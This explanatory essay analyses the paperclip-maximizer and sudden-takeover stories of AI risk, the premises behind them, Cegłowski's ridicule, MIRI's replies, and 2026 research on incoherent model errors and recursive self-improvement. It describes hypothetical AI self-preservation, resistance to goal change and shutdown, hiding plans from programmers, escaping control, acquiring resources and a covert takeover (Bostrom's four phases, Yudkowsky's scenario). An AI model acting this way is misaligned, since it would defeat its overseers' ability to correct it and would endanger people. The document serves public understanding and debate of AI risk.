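# Critics' ridicule of the paperclip and sudden-takeover stories

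## The paperclip and sudden-takeover stories and what they assume

The paperclip maximizer and the sudden takeover are two stories about how an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity. In the first, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips and the factories that make them. In the second, an AI improves itself until it far surpasses its makers, hides what it is doing, and takes power within hours, days or weeks, before anyone can respond. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave both stories their best-known forms. For many readers, the stories came to represent AI risk as a whole.

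The stories also drew ridicule from critics, the best known of whom are Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer and essayist; Ted Chiang, a science-fiction writer; Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard; Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory; and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years Meta's chief AI scientist. All five mix jokes with arguments, and readers need to know what the stories claim before they can tell the two apart.

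### The paperclip maximizer

The earliest known public mention of the paperclip idea is a passing remark with no factory or plot. On 11 March 2003, Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology, about hostile AIs that would share little with people beyond "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this goal seems stupid to us only because we judge it with a full set of human moral instincts.

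Bostrom (2003) supplied the plot that summer in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a short conference paper that uses paperclips twice, for different purposes. The first passage is in a list of ways a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, would differ from other inventions. Bostrom wrote that such a machine need not have humanlike motives. Its sole goal could be something "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to alter that goal. The second passage, some pages later, describes a cause and an outcome: a well-meaning team of programmers makes "a big mistake" in designing the goal system, and the machine converts first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

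The resistance follows from an argument in the same paper. Suppose an agent whose top goal is X considers changing itself to want Y instead. Judging by its current goal, it rejects the change, because an agent that wants Y will do less for X. Bostrom offered this as good news, because an AI that starts out friendly would have no reason to stop being friendly, but the argument applies equally to an AI that starts out wanting to make paperclips. He restricted the argument to machines with a definite, explicitly stated top goal, and observed that humans often have no such goal. Today's language models, which pick up their dispositions from training, do not obviously have one either.

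Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work on AI risk, gives a later, exact definition of the imagined agent as one that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, adds up the number of seconds each paperclip lasts over the lifetime of the universe. Nothing else enters the score, so a forest, a city or a person matters only as raw material, a help or an obstacle.

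Limiting the number of paperclips the machine is asked to make would not limit the effort it puts in. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* illustrates this with a variant of the story, which the investor Ian Hogarth recounts in *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*. A machine is told to make 1,000 paperclips and quickly does so. But its sensors could be wrong, and there is a tiny chance that only 999 exist, so it seizes all the resources it can reach to count them again. If the machine scores 1 when at least 1,000 paperclips exist and 0 otherwise, its expected score is the probability that they exist. Another count that raises this probability from 0.999999 to 0.9999999 also raises the expected score slightly. Even that small gain is reason enough to count again, because the scoring rule subtracts nothing for what the counting destroys.

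Yudkowsky has since said that most people took the wrong lesson from the example. He says he meant tiny, meaningless molecular shapes that happen to resemble paperclips. In his version, nobody asks for these shapes; the makers try to give the AI some other goal, but training leaves it with a preference that looks random to humans. Researchers call this an inner alignment failure, as opposed to an outer alignment failure, where the makers specify the wrong goal. The Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI risk, has retitled its wiki entry on the paperclip maximizer *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. An earlier version, still visible in the entry's edit history, traced the idea to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom around 2003; the current one credits Yudkowsky's mailing-list post.

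The surviving record only partly supports Yudkowsky. The March 2003 message predates the conference, though Bostrom may well have written his paper earlier, and the message doesn't indicate how the AI got its goal. In 2023 Yudkowsky offered $200 for an older message in which he remembered describing the molecules, but no such message seems to have been made public. In Bostrom's text, the cause is clearly a design mistake. The example has therefore had two meanings for most of its history, both about makers who fail to give an AI the goal they want.

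Popular retellings simplified it further. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun introduces the thought experiment as most people know it, asking readers to imagine giving a capable AI the single objective of manufacturing as many paperclips as possible. Elon Musk told a version with strawberries. Many readers take the story as a version of the old tales of the genie or King Midas, in which a foolish wish is granted literally. In these versions, somebody gives a stupid order and a machine carries it out too well. Neither Yudkowsky's message nor Bostrom's 2003 paper contains such an order.

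### The sudden takeover

The second story has an older root. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. In his 2003 paper Bostrom thought the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take "days rather than years", with a "perhaps" in front. *Superintelligence* turned the idea into a scenario with four phases, which a reading-group guide to the book, *Superintelligence 8*, sets out in order:

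1. Researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can work on its own design, and it becomes steadily more useful at improving itself.
2. The AI takes over most of that work. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, and it ends this phase strongly superintelligent.
3. It prepares in secret. It forms a robust long-term plan, behaves well in front of its programmers so that they do not switch it off, and escapes their control if it has to.
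4. It acts in the open, because by now nobody can stop it.

The second phase is recursive self-improvement: an AI improving AI, with each improvement helping to produce the next. Bostrom modelled it with a simple relation. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", his word for how strongly the system resists improvement:

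dI/dt = O / R

While people supply the effort O, growth depends on how many people work on the problem and how hard they work. Once the system itself supplies most of the effort, O rises with I. If O is proportional to I and R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R also falls as the system becomes more capable, growth is faster still, and the equation can make I infinite at a finite date. Bostrom did not take the infinity literally. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, points out that he offered the equations "for illustration only" and noted that one of his curves would fail as the system approached physical limits. The result depends on how R changes. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, the same equation gives slow growth or a stall.

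Enthusiasts and sceptics both use "foom", a comic-book word, for recursive self-improvement so fast that it looks like an explosion. "Hard takeoff" and "fast takeoff" mean the same thing. The word is associated with a long debate from 2008 between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, later collected as a book. Hanson doubted that a single project could pull so far ahead of the rest of the world. People who took AI seriously as a force in history were therefore disputing this step years before the critics arrived.

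Yudkowsky himself told the most vivid version in a 2023 podcast interview that Bankless published as *Full Transcript*. In it, a laboratory makes a large advance, perhaps because new investment pays for ten times as many chips. Its AI crosses a threshold, most obviously the ability to write the next AI, and the process accelerates. Without revealing itself, the AI emails instructions to companies that synthesise DNA and proteins, and pays an unsuspecting person to mix what they send. The mixture builds microscopic machines of diamond-like material that copy themselves using sunlight and air. A couple of days later, everyone on earth dies in the same second.

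### Illustration or forecast

The paperclip example was meant to show that intelligence does not automatically bring human values, and nobody offered it as a prediction. Bostrom called his 2003 paper a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas. According to the Alignment Forum entry, paperclips were a good choice because a paperclip maximizer is very unlikely to be built and carries no emotional charge, unlike a machine meant to cure cancer or win wars. A comment beneath Arbital's entry says that people in the field who warn that an AI will "become a paperclip maximizer" mean that it will pursue some goal that fails to match human preferences, and that the result will be as worthless to us as a universe of paperclips.

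Yudkowsky predicts the outcome of the takeover story, but not the parcels or the diamond machines. He told Bankless that this is the disaster an AI as clever as he is could devise, and that a cleverer one might find something better. He compares such an AI to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. People can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves. This makes the story hard to refute by attacking its details, since he doesn't claim to predict them. But the comparison assumes that a future AI would be superior to the whole of humanity, which is the point in dispute, while Stockfish's superiority is an established fact.

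Bostrom was more guarded. He argued for the forecast that a fast or moderate explosion was likely, and used the four phases to show how one could end in disaster. MIRI still uses such stories about artificial superintelligence (ASI) to teach. It says *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* is meant to correct false assumptions, such as that governments would have time to react.

Many people still took the stories as prophecy. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom, describes the strong reaction to *Superintelligence*. Musk told his Twitter followers that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and Bill Gates recommended the book. Few people who took the stories as prophecy can have known that Bostrom had concluded in 2003 that the overall risk seemed smallest if people built superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible.

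### The six premises

Without the paperclips and the parcels, the stories rest on six claims.

1. Orthogonality. Almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal.
2. Goal misspecification. The makers give the machine a goal that differs from what they want, whether through a bad instruction or through training that instils something else.
3. Instrumental convergence. Very different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.
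4. Fast recursive self-improvement, or foom.
5. Overpowering intelligence. A sufficiently intelligent AI could defeat humanity's efforts to stop it.
6. No adequate warning or correction. People do not notice the danger in time, or notice it and cannot put it right.

Orthogonality is a narrower claim than it sounds. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* presents it as a description of which minds could exist, without suggesting that all goals are equally good. The claim is compatible with a clever machine understanding morality. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had argued in a review of Bostrom's book that an AI able to manipulate people must grasp what they consider moral, and that getting it to follow that morality should then be easy. MIRI replied that one can understand a stranger's motives without coming to share them. The reply shows that a machine could understand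 morality without obeying it. Neither the reply nor orthogonality alone shows how often this would happen in machines that people actually build, so a paperclip maximizer may be possible and still never exist.

The argument relies on goal misspecification to close that gap. Yudkowsky's main evidence for it is human evolution. Natural selection "optimised" our ancestors only for passing on their genes, but they did not know what genes were. They acquired appetites that served reproduction in their old environment, and in the new one people with those appetites eat ice cream and use condoms. He concludes that training hard for one target does not guarantee a mind that wants that target. The example is strong evidence that this can happen but weaker evidence of how often it would, because evolution could not inspect its products or correct them along the way, and engineers can at least try.

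Instrumental convergence connects an odd goal to a catastrophe. A machine that wants paperclips needs matter and energy, and it cannot make any paperclips if someone switches it off. A machine with a different goal would have almost the same needs. The Alignment Forum entry describes an AI assigned to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, which converts all available mass into computers to work on it. The inference follows almost by logic alone for an agent that maximises without limit, but it is less clear how far it applies to systems with modest or muddled goals.

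The defenders claim less about the power of intelligence than their critics often report. MIRI says that Bostrom never called intelligence infinite or a superintelligence omnipotent. Humans are far from omnipotent, it argues, yet chimpanzees are at their mercy. Bostrom credits the AI with "superpowers" such as strategy, hacking, social manipulation and technological research. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can muster. MIRI's own illustration relies only on speed. AI scientists who think a million times faster than people would do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and some 2,700 years in a day. In a footnote, MIRI concedes that some discoveries require a particle accelerator, which takes time to build.

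The last premise often goes unstated, though Yudkowsky relies heavily on it. He told Bankless that scientists usually learn by failing, and that with fifty years and unlimited free retries people could work out how to give an AI the right goals. He fears that the first serious failure will kill everyone. In *Superintelligence* Bostrom likewise argued that an unfriendly superintelligence, once it existed, could prevent anyone from replacing it, and then "our fate would be sealed". If smaller failures come first and people learn from them, the disasters that end both stories no longer follow.

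The stories do not draw on the six claims equally.

| Premise | Paperclip maximizer | Sudden takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Orthogonality | Needed, and for a very strange goal | Needed in a weaker form: high intelligence must not bring good goals with it |
| 2. Goal misspecification | Needed | Needed, unless the AI seizes power on its makers' orders |
| 3. Instrumental convergence | Needed: it is why the machine takes everything | Needed: it is why the machine hides and strikes |
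| 4. Fast recursive self-improvement | Usual, but not needed | Needed |
| 5. Overpowering intelligence | Needed | Needed |
| 6. No adequate warning or correction | Needed | Needed; secrecy and speed provide it |

The fourth row matters most for what follows. Most tellings of the paperclip story include an intelligence explosion, but the Alignment Forum entry allows for a version without one, in which society hands more and more of its work to machines until a fairly ordinary AI can take over the rest with a narrow trick. A critic who disproves the intelligence explosion has therefore refuted the sudden takeover but not this slower paperclip story.

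Each story requires all its premises to be true, so moderate doubts about each one can add up to a large doubt about the whole. If six independent claims are each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all six are true is about 26 per cent. These six premises are not independent, however. An AI that improves itself in days is also more likely to overpower people and less likely to give warning, so evidence for premise 4 makes premises 5 and 6 more likely, and evidence against it makes them less likely.

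The stories do not assume that the AI is conscious or malicious. Bostrom left open whether an artificial intellect would have an inner life, and Yudkowsky's example in the 2003 mailing-list thread was a mathematical model of an agent that he called "superhumanly effectual, unalterably hostile, and nonsentient". When a Bankless host asked why the AI would hate us, Yudkowsky answered that it would not, because people are just made of atoms that it can use for something else. In these stories, "wants" is shorthand for a pattern of choices, as when people say that a chess program wants to win.

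### Jibes, outside-view arguments and objections

Yudkowsky complained in the same interview that eminent scientists mock the danger in passing without engaging with the arguments for it. Readers can check this complaint by asking which premise would become less likely if a given critic's remark were true.

An invented example of a jibe is "People who lie awake over paperclips should stay out of stationery shops." Even if this were true, machines would be no more likely to have good goals and no less likely to improve themselves quickly. A jibe makes the stories or their believers look foolish but doesn't weaken any of the six premises.

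Suppose somebody writes, "Every generation has had clever men who announced the end of the world, and every one of them was wrong." If true, this is a reason for caution about the next such announcement. But it isn't about any specific premise, and it would apply equally to a warning about comets. This is an outside-view argument, which is based on the kind of belief or believer rather than the content of the claim. Such arguments have some force, since a poor record is evidence about whom to trust. They are weakest where someone has already examined the content, because that examination is better evidence.

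A third invented sentence is: "Each improvement to an AI takes ten times as many experiments as the one before, and no amount of cleverness makes the experiments run faster." If that is true, R in Bostrom's equation rises steeply and premise 4 becomes much less likely. Premise 6 is weaker too, because slow progress leaves time to notice trouble. It doesn't affect orthogonality, goal misspecification or instrumental convergence. This is an objection to a premise, and the relevant evidence is how much experimental work each new generation of AI has required.

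Most real remarks mix ridicule with objection. A joke can contain an objection, and a serious paragraph can contain only ridicule. The question works on both if the reader first restates the remark as a plain claim that could be true or false.

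## Cegłowski's arguments against the premises

On 29 October 2016, Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk called "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People" at Web Camp Zagreb, a conference in Croatia. Its main title is also the title of Bostrom's book. He divided his case into inside arguments, about whether the claims are true, and outside arguments, in which he compared the belief to a religion and called it a distraction from present harms. Matthew Gray answered each of the eleven inside arguments in January 2017, in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*.

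Cegłowski began with a fear he considered legitimate, raised before the first atomic test in 1945, that the fireball could start a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere's nitrogen. Physicists at Los Alamos did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the answer, he said, because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has comparable laws for machine intelligence, so confident forecasts of disaster and confident dismissals are equally hard to justify.

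He then set out six premises he thought Bostrom's argument needs. Thinking minds exist. The brain is ordinary matter, so a machine could in principle do what the brain does. Many kinds of mind are possible, and human intelligence is not a ceiling. Computers can still become much smaller and faster. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics. Finally, whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself, and could do so very quickly.

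Cegłowski argued little against the first four premises. His list includes only one of the six claims behind the two stories, fast self-improvement. He introduced the other five later, when explaining why an AI might be "evil by default", much as a plant on an alien planet would probably be poisonous. Gray thought the outline was good but pointed out that Bostrom says only that self-improvement is useful for many goals, not that every general intelligence will want to improve itself.

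### The joke-telling robot

To show where the premises lead, Cegłowski imagined a team building a robot that tells jokes. Every day they redesign its software. At first the robot is barely funny ("What's grey and can't swim? A castle."), but it gets better and starts to help with its own redesign. While the researchers are home for the weekend, it recompiles itself over and over, and by Monday it is tens of thousands of times funnier than anyone who ever lived. It greets the researchers with a joke and they die laughing, as does everyone else who communicates with it. A few people manage to send messages begging it to stop. It replies that it doesn't care whether people live or die, and the reply is funny enough to kill them. Then it builds spaceships to look for new audiences.

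Cegłowski said he wanted to "vaccinate" his listeners against Bostrom's argument, not persuade them of it. His parody, which is mostly mockery, follows the original closely but replaces the paperclips with jokes. People who have laughed at its robot will presumably be harder to frighten with paperclips, but their laughter gives no reason to think the argument false. Replacing paperclips with jokes leaves all six premises as likely as they were before.

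One step in Cegłowski's robot story does contain an objection, which is that getting better at one thing may not make a machine better at everything. The robot practises being funny, but during the weekend it also becomes able to build spaceships. Cegłowski makes this jump easy to miss by having the robot become "a little bit funnier and a little bit smarter" each time. If the objection is right, a machine could quickly improve itself in one skill without becoming able to overpower anyone.

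### Whether intelligence is power

Cegłowski complained that nobody can say what general intelligence is. Depending on the speaker, it means humanlike reasoning, skill at designing AI, understanding of people, fluency with language or accurate prediction. Without a definition, he argued, we do not even know that there is a quantity to maximise. He suggested that human-level intelligence might be a compromise, and that despair might cripple any mind much smarter than ours. Or such a mind, he joked, might become obsessed with the risk of hyperintelligence and spend all its time blogging about it. The suggestion of a compromise is a real objection to fast self-improvement and to overpowering intelligence, because both require intelligence to keep rising, but he offered no evidence for it.

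Gray replied that the argument still works without the word. More working memory helps people with almost every demanding mental task. The abilities that let humans build submarines and particle accelerators must have evolved for very different problems, so some problem-solving abilities are very general. This is convincing about the gap between mice and people, but less so about abilities beyond the human level, where Cegłowski placed the possible compromise.

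Cegłowski uses animals in three more arguments against the premise of overpowering intelligence. In the first, he argued that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. Cegłowski knew that using Hawking might look offensive, but defended the example by saying that an AI would also start without a usable body. In the second, Einstein, whom he described as burly, could have tried force, but his intelligence would not have helped and the cat would have had a fair chance against him. The third is about Australian soldiers who hunted emus with truck-mounted machine guns in the 1930s, only for the birds to scatter and escape.

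Cegłowski's animal examples show that a large advantage in intelligence does not guarantee control over a less intelligent creature. The remaining question is whether humans facing an AI would be in the position of the cat.

Gray, writing for MIRI, disagreed with Cegłowski. He argued that an AI with an internet connection could trade shares, hire staff, make phone calls, rent computers and copy its own code. If it needed a cat in a carrier, it could pay someone to put it there. He also argued that people are easier to influence than cats, because they act on abstract ideas and respond to offers and threats. On the emus, he thought repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. For example, humans used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and later turned to traps, poison and birth control.

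Gray makes the stronger argument about cats, since a cat is hard to persuade largely because it cannot understand an offer. His rat example is less convincing, because humans have fought rats for thousands of years with an enormous advantage in intelligence, and there are still plenty of rats. The example shows intelligence gaining ground slowly, as knowledge and tools accumulate, but in the sudden-takeover story it has to win in days. A slow victory would be enough for the paperclip story, which has no deadline.

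Cegłowski's best argument about power is that ability belongs to a civilisation more than to any single mind. The argument would stand without the comedy he used to illustrate it, the American television show *Gilligan's Island*. One of the show's castaways is a brilliant professor who can make a radio out of coconuts, yet the group never manages to build a boat. Cegłowski said that Intel's best chip designers would likewise need centuries on a desert island before they could make chips again.

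Gray answered that a server farm would hold an Einstein on every blade (each thin computer in a rack), rather than one colossal Einstein. Each rack would therefore hold a village or more of Einsteins. When one learned something, all the others could know it immediately. Adding hardware would add Einsteins without any hiring or training, and they would start with everything humanity has written down.

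This provides colleagues and knowledge but not factories. Intel's designers would have one another and their expertise on the island, but no machines, pure chemicals or suppliers. A million copied Einsteins would lack the same things unless the human economy kept providing them. Unlike the castaways, an AI on the internet could buy what it needed, but it would depend on people for some time, and during that time they might notice and cut it off. Cegłowski's point therefore counts against a takeover within days, but it matters much less in a story where people hand over the factories themselves.

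### Poems or a factory

Cegłowski also said that he did not accept the orthogonality thesis at all. He argued that complex minds probably have complex motivations, and that this may be part of what it means to be intelligent. His example was a robot in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* that learns its purpose is to pass the butter and stares at its hands in despair. He predicted that a paperclip maximizer would write poems about paperclips or quarrel about them on Reddit. His argument relies heavily on these jokes, which give the machine a human reaction to a dull job without explaining why it would have one.

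Gray pointed to a company that tries to maximise its net present value. The goal is simple, but the organisation pursuing it is very complicated. He then imagined an agent that scores plans only by how many paperclips it expects them to produce, and that must choose between writing poetry and building a paperclip factory.

Suppose, using invented figures, that writing poetry has a 1 per cent chance of inspiring a reader to make 1,000 paperclips. Its score is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Suppose also that the factory has a 90 per cent chance of failing completely and a 10 per cent chance of producing a million paperclips. Its score is 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000, so the agent builds the factory. A critic could argue that poetry makes for a richer life, and the agent might understand the argument and even agree that this is what people value. The ranking would not change, because the score counts only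 paperclips. To change the agent's choice, the critic would have to convince it that poetry leads to more paperclips. Greater intelligence would make the agent's estimates more accurate, but it wouldn't add anything else to the score.

Gray defined the agent as caring only about paperclips, so the example proves by definition that a complex mind can have a simple goal, which is all that orthogonality asserts. Cegłowski had said that complex motivations were *likely*, which is a claim about the minds people will actually build. Language models get their dispositions from training, and Gray's example doesn't show whether training will produce something close to a single goal, a loose bundle of habits, or behaviour that changes with the wording of the request.

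Cegłowski's other argument about motives is based on a roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who lay around smoking and playing *World of Warcraft*. An AI might be just as idle, he argues, and might use its powers of persuasion only to get people to bring it brownies. This is an objection to instrumental convergence, since it implies that a very capable agent need not seek resources or improve itself.

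Gray conceded that humans are not maximizers and that this suggests people could build advanced AI to do limited tasks. He doubted that they would do so by default, because companies profit from systems that solve more problems more reliably, and nobody makes money from one that only plays *World of Warcraft*. He added that "maximization is easier to specify than laziness". The roommate is a good counterexample to the claim that every intelligent agent strives, but the defenders only need some powerful systems to strive, and commercial pressure makes that more likely.

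### Do capable models fail coherently?

Ten years after the talk, researchers have trained systems to examine. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least thirty, and split its average error into two parts:

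error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. They defined "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It runs from 0, when the model always goes wrong in the same way, to 1, when its errors have no consistent direction.

In a programming task with one automatic test, a model that fails on every attempt has an error of 1, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that fails on half its attempts has an average error of 0.5, of which 0.25 is bias squared and 0.25 is variance, so its incoherence is 0.5.

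The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, all well behind the best systems of late 2026. They answered multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, repaired real software, and responded to questions about AI safety. On every kind of task, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it answered differently nearly every time.

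Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone might explain the pattern. The researchers therefore compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were clearly more incoherent.

The results for model size were less clear. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent. On the hardest ones, their errors stayed as incoherent or became more so, a trend the researchers describe as noisy. The researchers also trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the networks learned where to go sooner than they learned to keep going there reliably.

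Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their conclusion supports Cegłowski's doubts about single-minded machines far better than his example of the robot with the butter does.

The paper drew sharp criticism on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people who worry about AI risk write. In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM first objected that the paper's measure captures the share of error that is inconsistent but ignores the total amount of error. In the programming example, a model that fails at random once in a hundred attempts has an incoherence of 0.99, although it succeeds 99 times. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent.

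RobertM also thought the results on size tended to contradict the abstract's emphasis. In the experiment with the mathematical surface, the small networks failed because they lacked ability, so he thought almost none of it could apply to a superintelligence with its own goals. In the paper's survey, people rated more intelligent entities, including organisations, as less coherent. RobertM thought this suggested only that coherence, as those people understood it, has little to do with the power to harm others.

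One of the researchers agreed with some of these points, replying that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured and that some of the writing had overstated what it meant for superintelligence.

The criticism is right about the name and about the leap to superintelligence. It does not refute the finding about length, which RobertM accepts as a result the paper could honestly have reported. The definition of incoherence cannot easily explain that finding either. In the programming example, harder tasks lead to more failures, which lower incoherence, but the researchers found higher incoherence on longer and harder tasks.

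But the measure describes only errors. A system could work steadily towards a goal for days and be muddled only when it failed. RobertM points out that AI companies are working hard to build systems that complete long tasks reliably. The evidence therefore makes it less likely that an ordinary malfunction will look like a paperclip maximizer, but it has much less bearing on a machine that succeeds at the wrong task.

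Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They chose tasks for which they believe the target was right. They worry that if developers train a model towards a badly chosen target, the mismatch would come to account for most of the error as the model becomes more capable and makes fewer errors of every other kind.

### Slavic pessimism

Cegłowski himself gave a reason to expect badly chosen targets. "We can't build anything right," he said, not even a secure webcam. He concluded that there is no hope of writing sound ethics into a machine that will rewrite itself thousands of times, especially if we get only one chance. He cited Ethereum, a system for turning contracts into software, where a design flaw let someone drain tens of millions of dollars.

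Cegłowski aimed this "Argument From Slavic Pessimism" at the plan to build a friendly superintelligence, and it is a strong argument against that plan. But it also supports the warnings he was mocking. If programmers always make mistakes, they are more likely to give a machine the wrong goal, as happens in Bostrom's 2003 paper, and less likely to correct it in time. Incompetence would make the world safer only if it also prevented people from building powerful machines, but flawed products can still work and sell, as insecure webcams do.

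Gray agreed with the pessimism and concluded that nobody should try to solve ethics in one go. In Gray's view, developers should instead build systems that do limited tasks, accept correction and have few side effects, so that a mistake is survivable. Yudkowsky, at the same institute, fears that people will not survive the first serious mistake. Cegłowski's argument doesn't help decide between them, because it is about how often people make mistakes, not how much harm each one does.

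A machine that rewrites itself is also a programmer, and some of its revisions could break it. This creates one difficulty for the sudden-takeover story.

### Data, brains and childhood

Cegłowski makes three arguments directly against fast self-improvement. In the argument from actual AI, which is serious and contains no jokes, he said that the successes of 2016 came from training fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data. He saw no obvious way to keep improving such a network except by training it again on more data. Gray replied that this might or might not be true, but that people should prepare for smarter machines even if they are far off.

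By 2026 the objection looked half right. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. So much could be improved besides the quantity of data. But they also cite an argument that most of this progress came from better data. If that is correct, Cegłowski was right that data mattered most but underestimated how much people could do with it.

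Cegłowski argued that a brain surgeon cannot find the part of his own brain that is good at surgery, operate on it, and repeat the procedure to become the greatest surgeon who ever lived. Brains are too interconnected for that, he said, and artificial networks may be too. He added a jibe at Ben Carson, the neurosurgeon turned politician. Gray replied that machines obviously differ from people in this way, because an AI that finds a faster way to do its calculations can patch itself and restart, or build a "child" that uses the new method.

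Gray is right that software, unlike surgeons, can do this, but interconnection still limits what each patch achieves. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that needs two processes, of which AI can improve only one. If each process uses half the computing, making one of them perfectly efficient can at most halve the total. Progress is quick for a while and then stalls, unless AI learns to improve the other process too. They call this pattern a growth spurt and think such spurts are likely.

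In his argument from childhood, Cegłowski says that intelligent creatures start out helpless and need years of contact with the world. An AI would also have to learn from events that take seconds or longer, and from people who think at human speed. His image of humans changing a baby superintelligence's figurative nappies is funny, but the objection about time is serious.

Gray replied that a system trained on one year of records from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) would have about fifty thousand years of medical experience. In Gray's calculation, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, has 100,000 consultations in 20 years, and the NHS has roughly that many every 3.6 hours.

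The calculation works for things that people have already recorded, or that a computer can simulate, such as games of Go. It doesn't help with questions nobody has investigated yet, which are common in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only a tenth of its research and development computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A machine has to wait for its experiments to finish, however fast it thinks.

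### How far AI speeds up AI research

Gray wrote that he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski's arguments if he stopped believing any one of five propositions. One was that AI can set off a self-improvement loop with doubling times "closer to weeks than to years". It is now possible to check how strong that loop is.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI, and that this speeds up its work. It adds that full self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without help, has not arrived and is not inevitable. Cunningham and colleagues collect the company's own figures. The lines of code each engineer merged per day increased about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers in 64 per cent of comparisons of research decisions, compared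 with 50 per cent for the 2025 Claude models. Staff who used it said it made them about four times as productive.

These figures come from a company describing its own product, and none of them directly measures how fast AI is improving. The amount of code can rise because the code is longer. People also misjudge their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

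In the economists' model, better algorithms make AI models more capable, more capable models add to the research effort, and more research effort finds better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1 per cent. The process runs away if the product of the three elasticities is above 1, because progress then gets faster even with no additional people or chips. If the product is below 1, the effect of each improvement fades and growth slows. Bostrom's equation also makes the rate of progress depend on effort and difficulty.

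For the return to research, they take a value of 1, because algorithms and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. For the effect of better algorithms on capability they take 6.5, on a scale built from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. The last elasticity, the effect of capability on research effort, is the one that nobody has measured well. Call it *x*. Progress feeds itself if

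1 × 6.5 × *x* > 1, so *x* > 0.15

In other words, each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

They estimate the actual gain by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that scores 16 points lower. They assume the older model gave researchers no measurable help, and they accept the fourfold figure for the sake of argument. That works out at 9 per cent a point, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly ninefold gain. On these numbers, AI speeds up AI research substantially, but the process does not yet sustain itself.

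The conclusion depends on uncertain inputs. The economists list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5 to 10 times a year. If the true figure were 10 and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and the 9 per cent estimate would exceed it. But the 9 per cent estimate is probably too high, which makes it less likely that the true value exceeds the threshold. The economists also think the effect of AI on research has been growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

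In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the nine economists wrote that shortages of data, chips or experiments might cause an acceleration to fade. They did not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The beginning of such a process would not have to be obvious either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. The ratio works like the reproduction number of an epidemic, so when it is above 1, each improvement leads to more than it did in the previous round. In this model an AI programme can cross that threshold before anyone sees progress speed up, so the lack of a visible explosion does not show that Cegłowski was right. The rapid progress of 2026 does not show that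 an explosion has begun, since progress can also be very fast without crossing the threshold, for example because companies keep buying more chips.

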